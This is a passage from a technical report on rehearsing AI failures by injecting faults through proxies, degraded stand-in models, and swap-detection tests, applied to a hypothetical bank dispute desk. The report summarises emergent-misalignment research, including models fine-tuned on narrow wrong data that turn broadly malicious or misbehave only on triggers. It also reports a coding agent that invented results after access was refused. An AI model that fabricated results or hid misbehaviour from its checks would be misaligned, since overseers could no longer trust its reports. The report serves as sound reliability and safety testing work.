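Random substitutions are easier to automate but harder to control. MCP-Injector replaces single characters to simulate a minor mistake, which may look like a typing error, and whole words to simulate an incorrect output, which may produce obvious nonsense. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) instead replaces a correct tool output with one that is plausible and valid in form but fails the task's success criterion. This takes more preparation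 but ensures that the error matters to the task.

The proxy can send the answer to a second model with an instruction to change one fact and keep the style. This handles varied wording, but the extra call adds delay, and the second model may change too much or nothing at all. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* describes a similar problem in source code. A change that stops a service from starting tests something quite different from a small defect that lets it keep running with bad data, so the tool needs explicit control over the size of each change. For text, a program can compare the two versions and discard any rewrite that changes more than one sentence.

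The third method adds an instruction to the request so that the real model writes the wrong answer itself. Dev Proxy's language-model failure plugin appears to work this way, although Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent. *Test my app with language model failures* says that the plugin intercepts responses and replaces them with synthetic ones, while the plugin's reference page says that it adds a message to the request in the system role, which normally carries an application's standing instructions. The reference page is the better guide because its examples are for a later version (3.0 rather than 1.0) and it specifies the exact change. A team can check which description is right by comparing the request that leaves the application with the one that reaches the provider.

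The plugin offers 15 types of failure:

| What goes wrong | Failure types |
|---|---|
| Facts | Hallucination; plausible but incorrect information; outdated information; contradictory information |
| Reasoning and confidence | Circular reasoning; overgeneralisation; overconfidence |
| Understanding of the request | Misinterpretation; failure to follow instructions; over-reliance on earlier conversation |
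| Form | Vagueness; needless detail; excessive disclaimers; wrong format or style |
| Fairness | Bias or stereotyping |

The plugin picks at random from all 15 failure types unless the developer names particular ones. Developers can also write their own. In its example, Microsoft instructs the model to use too much technical jargon and not to correct or explain its mistakes.

This breadth helps developers see how an application copes with bad answers in general, but the method has drawbacks for an exercise. "Plausible but incorrect" does not specify which fact will be wrong. A custom prompt could name the 60-day limit, but the model may still ignore it. The proxy also has no correct original to log, because the model never wrote one. It could send the unaltered request as well, but this doubles the calls, and the two answers may differ in ways unrelated to the fault. The reference page also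 lists no setting for the fault rate, so injecting a fault into 0.8% of conversations would require a custom plugin.

Some gateways can already add such instructions. Apache APISIX's *ai-prompt-decorator* adds system messages before or after the user's messages, and its sample configuration includes an instruction to end with an analogy. Dev Proxy can also use a local model as a stand-in, answering from it instead of the real one.

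Fixed substitution is the best choice for the dispute desk because the third call returns the limit in a named field, which the proxy can change without altering anything else.

### What can undo or spread an altered answer

Streamed responses are harder to change. If the proxy has already passed on "120" when "days" arrives, it is too late to change the number. The proxy can always hold back the last few words, which adds a slight delay, or wait for the whole answer, which makes the application look frozen. A second model that rewrites the answer usually has to wait for all of it, so it adds a timing fault to the value fault. A proxy can also damage streams by accident. Kong once fixed a bug in its gateway that let through partial words from some models, and it reports that streaming requests to Amazon's Bedrock service crashed when a cache was switched on. The desk's third call avoids the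 problem because no customer sees its output directly.

A cache between the application and the proxy stores the altered answer for reuse. It may then serve that answer to customers who were not selected in the draw, or to anyone after the exercise has ended. A cache on the provider's side of the proxy stores only the original answer. The bank's proxy sits in front of the gateway, so the gateway's cache holds no altered answers.

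Conversation memory is harder to protect. Applications commonly send earlier messages back to the model with each new request, so a wrong limit can reappear in those messages long after the proxy has stopped. But if the fourth call includes the bank's rules, the model may detect the conflict and restore the 120-day limit in the final reply. The organisers therefore need to record both what the proxy returned and what the customer would have read.

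Retries can hide a fault almost completely. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of failing and the application tries up to three times, only 2.7% of requests (0.3³) fail for the user. This is realistic for a brief fault, but a lasting fault should persist across retries. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* includes the recovery attempt number in the seed for each random draw, so each retry gets a new draw and researchers can still reproduce the run. The desk's proxy leaves the attempt number out, so a retry returns the same wrong limit.

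A safety filter may block the altered answer before any person sees it. This shows that the filter worked but doesn't test the staff, so the organisers must be able to distinguish it from cases where a reviewer caught the error. They can test the staff alone by placing the fault after the filter. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses interceptors that can override a filter's verdict, which would let organisers rehearse a bad answer and a failed filter together. Filters can also interfere with the instruction method, since a request to simulate incorrect answers may look like an attack.

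### Marking injected responses

Organisers must mark every altered response so they can find it afterwards, but the mark must not alert the people being tested. MCP-Injector tags its responses with a header, a line of technical information sent with the response, so logging software can separate synthetic faults from real ones. Seyedghorban and colleagues put the mark in the trace, the step-by-step record of a run, with fields for the type of fault and the rule that triggered it. Both methods suit a laboratory, but in an exercise the engineers investigating the bad answers will look at the same headers and traces, and a field called "fault.injected" would end the investigation by revealing that the fault was planted. Even an ordinary header can reveal that a model was substituted. Kong's gateway, for example, has one that names the model that answered.

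A safer mark is an ID that looks like any other request number. A separate log, which only the organisers can open, links the ID to the fault. This partly solves the problem with HSEEP's rule that planners should mark exercise messages, because the message is marked but participants cannot tell. It does not help a real customer who receives the message, so the desk's specification uses scripted customers.

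The log also shows whether the proxy injected faults as specified. Short-lived faults made up almost 9% of the entries in MCP-Injector's fault profile, but only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired. A permanent fault, once drawn, fires on every later matching call, and the intermittent schedule fired much less often than its design formula implied. Iannillo and colleagues could report this because they had logged every fault, whereas a team that kept only the configuration file would have believed it had tested intermittent faults.

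### One altered answer at the dispute desk

At 13:42 a scripted customer asks about a card payment made 41 days ago. The first two calls pass through the proxy unchanged. The third matches the rule, and the hash of the customer's number gives 0.091, which is below the afternoon rate of 0.16. The proxy therefore forwards the request, waits for the real response and changes one field, the limit. At the morning rate of 0.008, the same customer would have received the correct limit.

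The fourth call drafts the reply from the altered field, and the filter finds nothing wrong with it. When the conversation ends, the organisers' log contains this entry:

```
ID:               req-7f3a91c2
Specification:    limit-60, version 3
Time:             13:42:07
Place:            conversation 20418, call 3 of 4, attempt 1
Draw and rate:    0.091, 0.160
Original:         {"outcome": "eligible", "age": "41 days", "limit": "120 days"}
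Returned:         {"outcome": "eligible", "age": "41 days", "limit": "60 days"}
Status and delay: 200; 0.9 seconds, of which the proxy added 0.004
Final reply:      "You can dispute this payment within 60 days of making it."
Filter:           passed
Human review:     not selected
```

The altered answer is consistent because a payment made 41 days ago is within both limits. If the payment had been 75 days old, the same substitution would have produced a reply that accepted the dispute but quoted a limit that ruled it out. A reviewer could have caught that contradiction without knowing the bank's rule. The organisers should either script only payments less than 60 days old or change the outcome along with the limit. They should decide before the exercise, because the first option tests a reply that gives an eligible customer the wrong deadline, while the second tests one that rejects a valid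 claim.

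## What fault-injection experiments on AI agents have found

At the dispute desk, another model call receives the altered limit before any person sees it. The type of fault and the way the bank has connected its calls both affect whether that call catches the error. Researchers have tested both factors on AI agents, usually by comparing an agent's success on a benchmark task, a standard problem with a fixed scoring method, with and without an injected fault.

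Two of the earlier frameworks mostly reproduce familiar software faults. Iannillo (2025) built ChaosLLM, which sits between an agent and its environment and imitates failures such as tool crashes and timeouts. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) injects timeouts, rate limits, partial responses and changed data formats in four simulated domains, and scores the state of each domain after the agent finishes. Later experiments also examine how agents behave when there is no sign that something has gone wrong.

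### Wrong values are harder to notice than errors

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared loud faults, which give the agent an error message, with quiet ones, which don't. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and each of the 1,920 trials had either one scheduled fault or none. The three loud faults were a timeout, a missing tool, and a call that failed as if one of its parameters had been renamed. The quiet fault let the call succeed but changed the result, for instance by moving a number by 20 to 60%. The desk's change from 120 days to 60 would fall within that range. A separate model, which did not know whether a trial contained a fault, judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

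Agents reacted to 91.3% of loud faults and 58.8% of quiet ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked normally, so the 58.8% figure overstates how well they detected quiet faults. Compared with that baseline, quiet faults raised the rate of reports by 32 percentage points and loud faults by 64.5. The three loud faults called for different responses but had almost the same detection rate, which suggests that agents were reacting to the error message itself.

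*AgentCheck* reports a similar pattern in a smaller experiment with five agent configurations. On average, the agents passed between 8.6 and 10 runs out of ten when a tool failed to run properly, depending on the fault, and between 4.2 and 5.2 when the tool returned bad data.

An agent can notice a fault and still fail to recover from it. Kraishan scored recovery by whether the agent left its environment in the same state as in a run without faults. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline. A missing tool lowered the match rate to 39.9%, while the other faults, including the quiet one, left it at about 60%. The score misses harm that doesn't change the environment's final state, as when an agent reads a wrong value and repeats it to the user. A customer of the dispute desk could receive the wrong deadline even though all the bank's records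 were correct.

Iannillo and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which agents finished their tasks but did them badly. To choose realistic faults, they classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public software projects that offer tools to agents. Explicit errors made up 71% of the faults they chose, and 91% of all faults were permanent. Depending on the model and agent framework, agents still completed 88 to 97% of runs under these faults, but their average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of ten. A bank that monitored only whether its agent finished would have seen little change.

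Most of those faults were obvious and persistent, so the fall in quality reflects the loss of a tool more than a failure to notice errors. The fall may also be larger than in a typical deployment, because people are more likely to report bugs that persist. Some high scores were misleading too. In one run, the agent did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for tool use.

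### Truncated answers do more harm than plain errors

The faults in those experiments came from tools. *AgentChaos*, which Tan, Sun and colleagues published in 2026, instead alters the model's responses by changing the code that sends an agent's HTTP requests. It has six basic types of fault: errors, timeouts, empty responses, truncated responses, garbled text and the wrong format. Each can affect either the text or a tool call, and can occur once, on every call, on the first three calls, or on each call with a probability of 30%. That makes 48 configurations, and another 17 combine faults or vary their position, for a total of 65.

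Truncated and empty responses did more damage than server errors and timeouts. Agents usually retry after an error, but they can mistake a truncated response for a complete one, and the next agent then works from it. AgentChaos cuts truncated responses off at 30% of their length.

Truncation was also the hardest fault to diagnose afterwards. Existing methods identified it correctly only 4.3% of the time, though their accuracy across all fault types reached nearly 53%. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* adds that developers tend to blame truncation on the model's limited ability. In an exercise, a team that made this mistake might switch to a better model and leave the broken connection in place.

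These results do not show how harmful a fluent wrong answer is compared with other faults. According to the software page, value faults are the most dangerous in practice, but garbled text lowered success by less than 7 points in the same experiments. The basic value faults in AgentChaos are easy for a reader to spot, and only a few of the combined scenarios, such as outdated values in a tool call, resemble the dispute desk's 60-day limit.

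### The arrangement of agents matters, but so does the fault

AgentChaos compared systems that divide work among several agents. In MapCoder, a pipeline, one agent plans a program, another writes it and another debugs it. MAD has agents debate an answer, AutoGen pairs an agent that writes code with one that runs it, and EvoMAC has several agents revise their work repeatedly. The table gives the average drop in success rate, in percentage points, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

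| Model behind the agents | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |

In AgentChaos's results, the pipeline system, MapCoder, was much more fragile than the other three systems. A single fault early in a pipeline could lower success by up to 84%, since every later step depended on the damaged one. The paper describes the ranking of the systems as identical for all four models, but only MapCoder's last place is. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and the second most with each of the other models.

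A fifth system, the single agent Mini-SE, lost only 0.87 points, but it was tested on SWE-bench Pro, a different benchmark with larger software tasks. A system that already fails many tasks also has fewer successes to lose. According to the project's code repository, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, the researchers rebuilt all five systems on one Google toolkit, which makes them easier to compare, although the original versions might handle errors differently.

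In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) covered more of the faults that happen inside a group of agents. Their 15 fault types include impossible plans, lost memory, invented facts and contradictory instructions. They injected these faults by changing prompts, rewriting an agent's output before it reached the next agent or tool, and misdirecting messages. They measured the share of tasks that a system could solve without a fault and still solved with one.

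The researchers report that closed-loop designs, in which one agent checks the work and sends it back for correction, neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear designs collapse. When the injected fault was an impossible plan, Table-Critic, which has such a loop, kept more than 89% of its successes, while MetaGPT, which works in a fixed sequence, kept as little as 44%. However, Table-Critic was answering questions about tables and MetaGPT was writing code, so some of the gap may come from the tasks. MetaGPT did better when the researchers removed essential information, keeping over 90% of its successes because its agents could look the information up in a shared pool of messages. Camel, in which two agents talk only to each other, kept about 67%.

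*When Messages Go Wrong* ran the same 100 tasks through three arrangements of agents, in more than 29,000 runs, and disturbed the messages between the agents. A flat arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of runs with faults, compared with 3.3% for a sequence and 3.2% for a hierarchy. Nearly all of this advantage came from faults at one point, where an agent hands its evidence to another that verifies it or makes the decision. When a fault occurred there, the flat arrangement often had another route to the evidence. At the two earlier points tested, the arrangements differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. Switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19 to 27% of the failed runs, while switching to another model rescued at most 4.5%.

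About a fifth of the failures in these runs gave no immediate signal, but the share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing. By contrast, message faults barely affected MetaGPT in Jia and colleagues' tests, where it kept over 93% of its successes. Those faults were loops, repeated copies and messages to the wrong agent. MetaGPT's ordinary software can filter these out, but filtering cannot restore missing text.

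The dispute desk is also a sequence. Including the bank's rules in the fourth call would give that call a second source for the time limit, but only if the rules themselves were correct. The protection in *When Messages Go Wrong* likewise failed when the same fault affected every available source of evidence.

### Stronger models are not always more robust

In MetaGPT, a stronger model did help against invented facts. The system kept 45% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3, because GPT-5 more often checked what it received against the original task.

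The order reversed when Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to trust the other agent's answers without checking them, and then put errors into those answers. The system kept 6% of its successes with GPT-5 and 71% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 had followed the bad instruction more closely. One could call this correct behaviour, since a model that ignores its instructions causes other problems. A checking agent's reliability depends on its prompt, so a mistaken edit to that prompt is a fault worth rehearsing in an organisation's exercises.

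More deliberation did not clearly help either. Kraishan paired ordinary models with reasoning models from the same family, which work through a problem before answering. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered at about the same rate. There were only three pairs, and one had trouble making tool calls in the required form, so the result is a reason not to assume that reasoning models are safer, but it supports little beyond that.

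Iannillo and colleagues compared the 20-billion-weight and 120-billion-weight versions of one open model. Under faults, the smaller version completed 95.6% of runs and the larger 91.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Relative to their scores without faults, the two did equally well, though the results are also consistent with a modest advantage for either.

The agent framework may have mattered more. Agents built with LangChain lost less quality than those built with OpenAI's toolkit, even though they encountered slightly more faults per run (2.3 against 1.8). The statistical evidence for this difference was weak.

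### Retrying, stopping and doing things twice

*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* found that agents recovered from only 3.3 to 25.9% of malformed tool calls. Some recovered by detecting that the intended change had not happened and trying again, and others by comparing the call with the tool's required format.

Where an error message appears in the conversation can change how a model responds to it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) varied the position of the feedback while keeping its content the same. When a temporary error appeared in the tool's own message, the usual place, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was the right response. When the researchers deleted the failed exchange and described the error in the user's message, those five almost always acted correctly.

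Deleting the failed exchange made Llama models much less likely to stop correctly after an error they could not fix. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 95% of cases with the usual format, but in only 2% when a note with guidance replaced the exchange. Keeping the exchange and adding the same note as a new user message raised the figure to 100%. This format also helped in a small trial with a coding agent. When a data service refused access, the agent with the added note reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the note, it wrote a file of invented results in a third of runs with one model and half with another. The format made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks.

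Organisers who inject an error should therefore pass it to the model in exactly the form their own software uses. If the error code arrives in a different place, the model could recover better or worse than it would from a real error.

Even a sensible retry can cause harm. If the dispute desk's tool issues a refund but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again may refund the customer twice. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this kind of failure with 96 stored model responses and a separate record of what the target system had done. Across 200 pairings of a crash with a repeated request, each of three simpler setups performed 117 actions twice.

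The full setup duplicated no actions. It logged each action before attempting it, gave it a fixed ID that the target could recognise, and checked with the target after a crash. Without that last check there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action, the software could not tell whether the action had happened. With these safeguards, the full setup ran at about one-seventh of the speed of the simplest one. The experiment used no live model, so it tested the software around an agent but not how the model would respond to an uncertain outcome.

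### How far the results apply to a live exercise

The experiments estimate how much damage a fault does once it occurs, but not how often faults occur in service. Even the faults that Iannillo and colleagues took from real reports reflect only how common each type is relative to the others. Results also depend on the task. In the same experiment, scores fell by 97% on a task that used live data about games and by 19% on one that converted units. AgentChaos, MAS-FIRE and Kraishan used models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may catch more errors.

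These experiments involved almost no people. Nobody was on duty to receive an alarm, and Iannillo and colleagues explicitly excluded workflows that involve a human. A figure such as 58.8% therefore describes only one possible line of defence. The bank would still need an exercise to learn whether its reviewers catch what the agent misses, or whether they check less carefully because an agent has already handled the case. There were also no customers to complain about a wrong answer or act on it.

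Agents may also recognise that they are in a test. HumanEval is public, so models may have seen its problems in training. Kraishan's instructions did not mention the experiment, but they told agents to keep working if a tool behaved unexpectedly, which could have been a hint. If suspicion makes an agent more careful, detection rates in such tests will be higher than in everyday use.

Two experiments bear on this indirectly. In *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun, Min and colleagues found that a short disclaimer helped models detect silent errors when they had to accept or reject a single output. When Kraishan told two models to check every result in the middle of a longer task, their detection of quiet faults was essentially unchanged, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. However, being told to check is different from suspecting a test, and Kraishan did not measure suspicion. Where the provider makes a model's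 reasoning visible, organisers of an exercise can search it for mentions of a test and compare how the agent recovers with and without them.

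## Degraded substitute models as stand-ins for a failing model

A proxy that changes 120 days to 60 produces one error that the organisers chose in advance. It is less suited to imitating a model that has deteriorated in general, misreading some complaints and occasionally overlooking a rule but still settling most disputes correctly. To imitate this, the organisers can use a stand-in model, a deliberately worse model that answers in place of the real one during an exercise. A proxy or gateway still routes the traffic, and the same draw by customer number can decide which customers get the stand-in, but the stand-in produces the errors.

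With a degraded substitute model, the organisers do not know beforehand which answers will be wrong. They also have no correct original answer to log, just as when a proxy adds an instruction to the request.

Like the stand-in, a fallback model replaces the real one, but the bank chooses it to perform well. The stand-in and the fallback should be different models. Otherwise, engineers who correctly respond to bad answers by switching to the fallback will see more of the same errors.

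### Eight ways to make a stand-in

| Method | Real failure it resembles | How finely organisers can adjust it | Cost | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older or smaller model | An undisclosed swap or a routing mistake | Only in steps, from one available model to the next | Low | Different style and speed |
| Heavy quantisation (storing weights at lower precision) | A provider saving on computing | A few steps, such as 8, 4 or 3 bits | Needs the weights and hardware to run them | Changed speed; garbled text at very low precision |
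| Less reasoning effort | A changed default | A few settings | Usually less than normal use | Replies arrive sooner |
| Truncated context | Lost conversation history | Finely, message by message | Low | The desk asks customers for details they have already given |
| Corrupting system prompt | A bad prompt update | Wording is easy to change, but the effect is hard to predict | Low | The model may mention the instruction or ignore it |
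| Noise in sampling or weights | A numerical or hardware bug | Very finely | Usually needs the weights | Strange words |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers | A faulty model update | By the share of wrong examples, but unevenly | Data, training and a lot of testing | Bad behaviour on other subjects |
| A person answering as the model | Any failure the person can act out | Loosely | Staff time | Delays and inconsistent replies |

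A bank that rents a closed model can change the effort setting, the context and the prompt, pick another model from the same provider or, if the provider allows it, fine-tune the model. It cannot quantise the model or add noise to its weights.

Another model from the same family is the hardest replacement to notice. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared text from 13 models and found that models from the same family resembled each other more than models of similar size did. The organisers still have to measure the difference in quality, because a small recent model may sort complaints as well as the large one it replaces.

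Quantisation gives only coarse control over how much a model degrades. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found almost no loss of accuracy at 8 bits, while the loss at 4 bits depended heavily on the method and the task. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), the best 8-bit versions lost less than one point. At 3 bits, a model with 1.5 billion weights lost over 10% and one with 32 billion lost 3%. An organiser who wants a drop of exactly five points may find that no setting produces it. Results on short test questions may not carry over to longer tasks, since *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) notes that most earlier evaluations used limited inputs and outputs.

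Adding noise can degrade a model in much smaller steps. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark that makes graded variants of nine open models by adding random noise to the weights, deleting from about one weight in a million to all of them, or fine-tuning for 1 to 4,096 steps. These scales measure the size of the change to the model, so an organiser would still have to find out how many wrong answers each level of change causes.

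People imitate a faulty model poorly. Jansen and Colombo (2022), in *Wizard of Errors*, asked ten design students to play an image-recognition system that labelled 12 cooking ingredients. The screen showed each student's running accuracy. They averaged 59.1% when the target was 50%, and 68.7% when it was 70%. They preferred understandable mistakes, such as flour for oats, and hardly ever chose an absurd one, such as carrots. They also got coconut oil wrong 85% of the time, apparently because some of them did not know it well, compared with about 32% for the other ingredients. A preference for plausible errors might suit the dispute desk, but people could handle only a few of its 1,000 conversations an hour. One researcher interviewed for *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) recommended giving the person a narrow task and letting software add the errors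 and delays.

### Does a weak model fail like a broken one?

The main objection to stand-ins is that a weak model and a broken strong one make different mistakes. A weak model fails mostly on hard cases, while a broken one can get an easy case wrong and then get it right a minute later. Staff who have practised with a weak model may learn to double-check only complicated disputes, and could then miss errors in simple ones if the next real failure affects cases at random.

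Two of the bugs behind Anthropic's degraded answers in August 2025 support the objection. One put stray Thai characters in answers, and the other dropped the most likely token. These errors had little to do with how hard the question was, and an older or smaller model would not reproduce them. Adding noise to the sampling would imitate them more closely. A weak model may also exaggerate the harm, because it would probably recover from an isolated mistake less often than Claude did.

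The three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026, however, lowered effort, discarded reasoning and imposed a word limit without changing the model's weights. Organisers can apply similar settings to the bank's own model, so the stand-in is the same model, badly configured, and the objection does not apply.

In some cases the failure may be a swap to a weaker model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. Of 24 endpoints (addresses that each offer a named model), 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's replies with those of known models. Through Google's own interface, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a medical benchmark. Three shadow services offering the model each scored about 37%. These low scores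 do not prove a swap, because running a service badly could also lower them. Still, an organisation that buys through a reseller has good reason to rehearse its response to one.

The objection is therefore strong for numerical bugs but weak for configuration changes and model swaps. A bank that wants to rehearse a bad configuration should start with its own model and use a smaller one only if the scenario involves a model swap.

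### When narrow wrong answers spread

Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers looks like the most direct way to make it wrong about one subject. It is also the riskiest, because the effects can spread beyond that subject. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. They call this effect, which they first reported in 2025, emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models, so a stand-in made from a strong model carries more of this risk.

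Training a model on wrong advice has the same effect as training it on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using incorrect answers on subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which is a problem because exercises usually need subtle errors. A stand-in the bank trained to misstate time limits might also advise a customer to forge a receipt.

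Mixing correct answers in with the wrong ones helps only up to a point. When Wang and colleagues did this, mild misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect answers for health advice and 75% for code. An internal feature that they associate with a "toxic persona" became more active at 5%, while the model still passed the behavioural test. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the same amount of bad data caused more misalignment when it covered more domains.

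Changing the share of wrong examples in the fine-tuning data is also an unreliable way to set a stand-in model's accuracy. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that was between 10 and 90% correct. In finance, health and law, performance rose sharply between 10 and 25% correct and changed little above that. They write in the abstract that 10 to 25% incorrect data badly degrades performance, but in the results section they call the effect insignificant. Their reference point for fully correct data was the original model without fine-tuning, so the comparison cannot separate harm done by wrong data from harm done by fine-tuning. A bank would have to measure how the share of wrong examples affects the accuracy of its own stand-in model.

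Organisers may be able to reduce the hazard by putting a request for wrong time limits into every training example and repeating it in the system prompt during the exercise. When Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code but had the user ask for it explicitly, for instance for teaching, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. Organisers would have to test whether a similar approach works for their own task.

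A second round of training can also help. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment by retraining on 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%, but that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on correct answers about an unrelated subject might therefore remove most of the broad misbehaviour but keep part of the planted error, which is roughly what an organiser wants.

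Passing a general safety test is not enough to clear a fine-tuned stand-in. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, models misbehaved more when a question resembled the format of their training data, and some misbehaved only when a particular trigger was present. The bank should therefore test with the desk's own prompts and format. A suitable test design appears in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which measures how far fine-tuning has shifted eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, compares the result with a harmless fine-tune, and reports lost ability separately. The separate measure is useful because a stand-in is meant to lose ability but not to become misaligned. The same paper reports that researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely, so a bank cannot work out a safe recipe from theory. Fine-tuned stand-ins should be run on a test copy with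 scripted customers. If the exercise has to reach real customers, a fixed substitution is far easier to predict.

### Checking a stand-in before the exercise

Whatever the method, the organisers should first run the stand-in and the real model on the same set of old disputes. The replies need the same fields, status codes and reason for stopping. The delays should have a similar spread, which is easier to arrange with a faster stand-in because a proxy can delay a reply but cannot speed one up. To check tone, the organisers can show unlabelled pairs of correct replies to a few colleagues who will not take part. If these colleagues can regularly pick out the stand-in, the reviewers can too.

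Next comes the gap in accuracy. Suppose the real model settles 90% of disputes correctly and the organisers want a stand-in that settles 85%. To confirm the difference they need enough graded answers for an 80% chance of detecting it (the power of the test), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference (the significance level). The usual approximation for the number of answers in each group is

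n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The terms in the middle measure how much the scores vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a small gap takes a very large sample.

| Fall in accuracy | Graded answers per group |
|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | about 60 |
| 90% to 80% | about 200 |
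| 90% to 85% | about 680 |
| 90% to 87% | about 1,770 |
| 90% to 89% | about 14,700 |

If both models answer the same disputes, the organisers often need fewer of them. Suppose the real model alone is right on 7% of the disputes and the stand-in alone is right on 2%. About 280 disputes are then enough, because the many cases on which the models agree no longer add noise.

The same arithmetic limits what the exercise can show. The desk's reviewers read 240 conversations a day, so 680 would take them nearly three days. Even if the bank already knew its normal accuracy exactly, it would need about 315. The reviewers read only 60 in a three-hour afternoon, so their error statistics are unlikely to reveal a five-point fall. A reviewer may well recognise a single bad answer, though, and raise the alarm.

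Finally, the organisers should look at where the errors occur. A stand-in that is five points worse overall could make all its additional mistakes while sorting complaints, and then it would not test the people who check time limits. The organisers can route only the third call to the stand-in, which keeps the errors in the step where the desk applies the bank's rules, and then count the errors by type of dispute.

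### Tests that can reveal the swap

Grading replies is slow, but a bank can detect a changed model without it by testing whether the replies still come from the same source. In Gao and colleagues' method, the tester collects replies to the same prompts from a trusted copy and from the service, then compares them character by character or token by token. If replies match less often between the two sources than within each one, the models probably differ. With ten replies to each of about 25 prompts, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation, 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit.

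This test works poorly when only some of the answers come from a substitute model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it did no better than chance when the substitute supplied 20% of the answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed a more sensitive test, designed partly to prevent a dishonest provider from recognising the test questions and sending them to the real model.

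*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for swaps that affect only some requests. A local copy of the advertised model scores how surprising each reply is. The test then adjusts for changes that affect all replies, such as a different sampling temperature (the randomness in word choice), and counts the replies that still look odd. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected at least 69% of swaps in 13 of 16 settings. In a matched comparison on short replies, versions of the two older tests detected none.

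The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. The test caught it 33% of the time on short replies and 69% on long ones from one provider, and almost never on long replies from the developer's own platform. An organiser who wants an inconspicuous stand-in could therefore use the previous release. An honest service that added its own system prompt was also flagged in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

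Mei and colleagues' test needs the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models, but Chauvin and colleagues' method needs only the model's replies. It looks for very short prompts to which two first words are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change to the model shifts which word it tends to choose. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year for an average endpoint in their sample. Over 23 days they detected lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints, and one provider, Together AI, confirmed in its changelog that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one. They found no suitable prompts for roughly a fifth of the endpoints they tried. For services that act through tools, *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools the model chooses.

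If the bank runs such a monitor, the stand-in may set it off within the hour. That is a real success if the exercise imitates a model swap, but misleading if it imitates lost conversation history. The monitor's short prompts have no history to lose, so the real event would not have triggered it. To imitate lost history, the organisers should degrade the real model's context and keep its weights unchanged.

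### One stand-in for several organisations

Suppose a regulator runs an exercise for several banks. It can give them all the same stand-in or a different one each, and the choice affects how often they are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the relationship. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, then

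P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two stand-ins that each get 15% of disputes wrong will both be wrong on 2.25% of disputes if their errors are independent, and on 15% if their errors coincide completely. A correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between the text answers of different models, gives 5.4%. If the banks shared a single stand-in, the figure would normally still be below 15%, because their prompts and rules differ and sampling is partly random.

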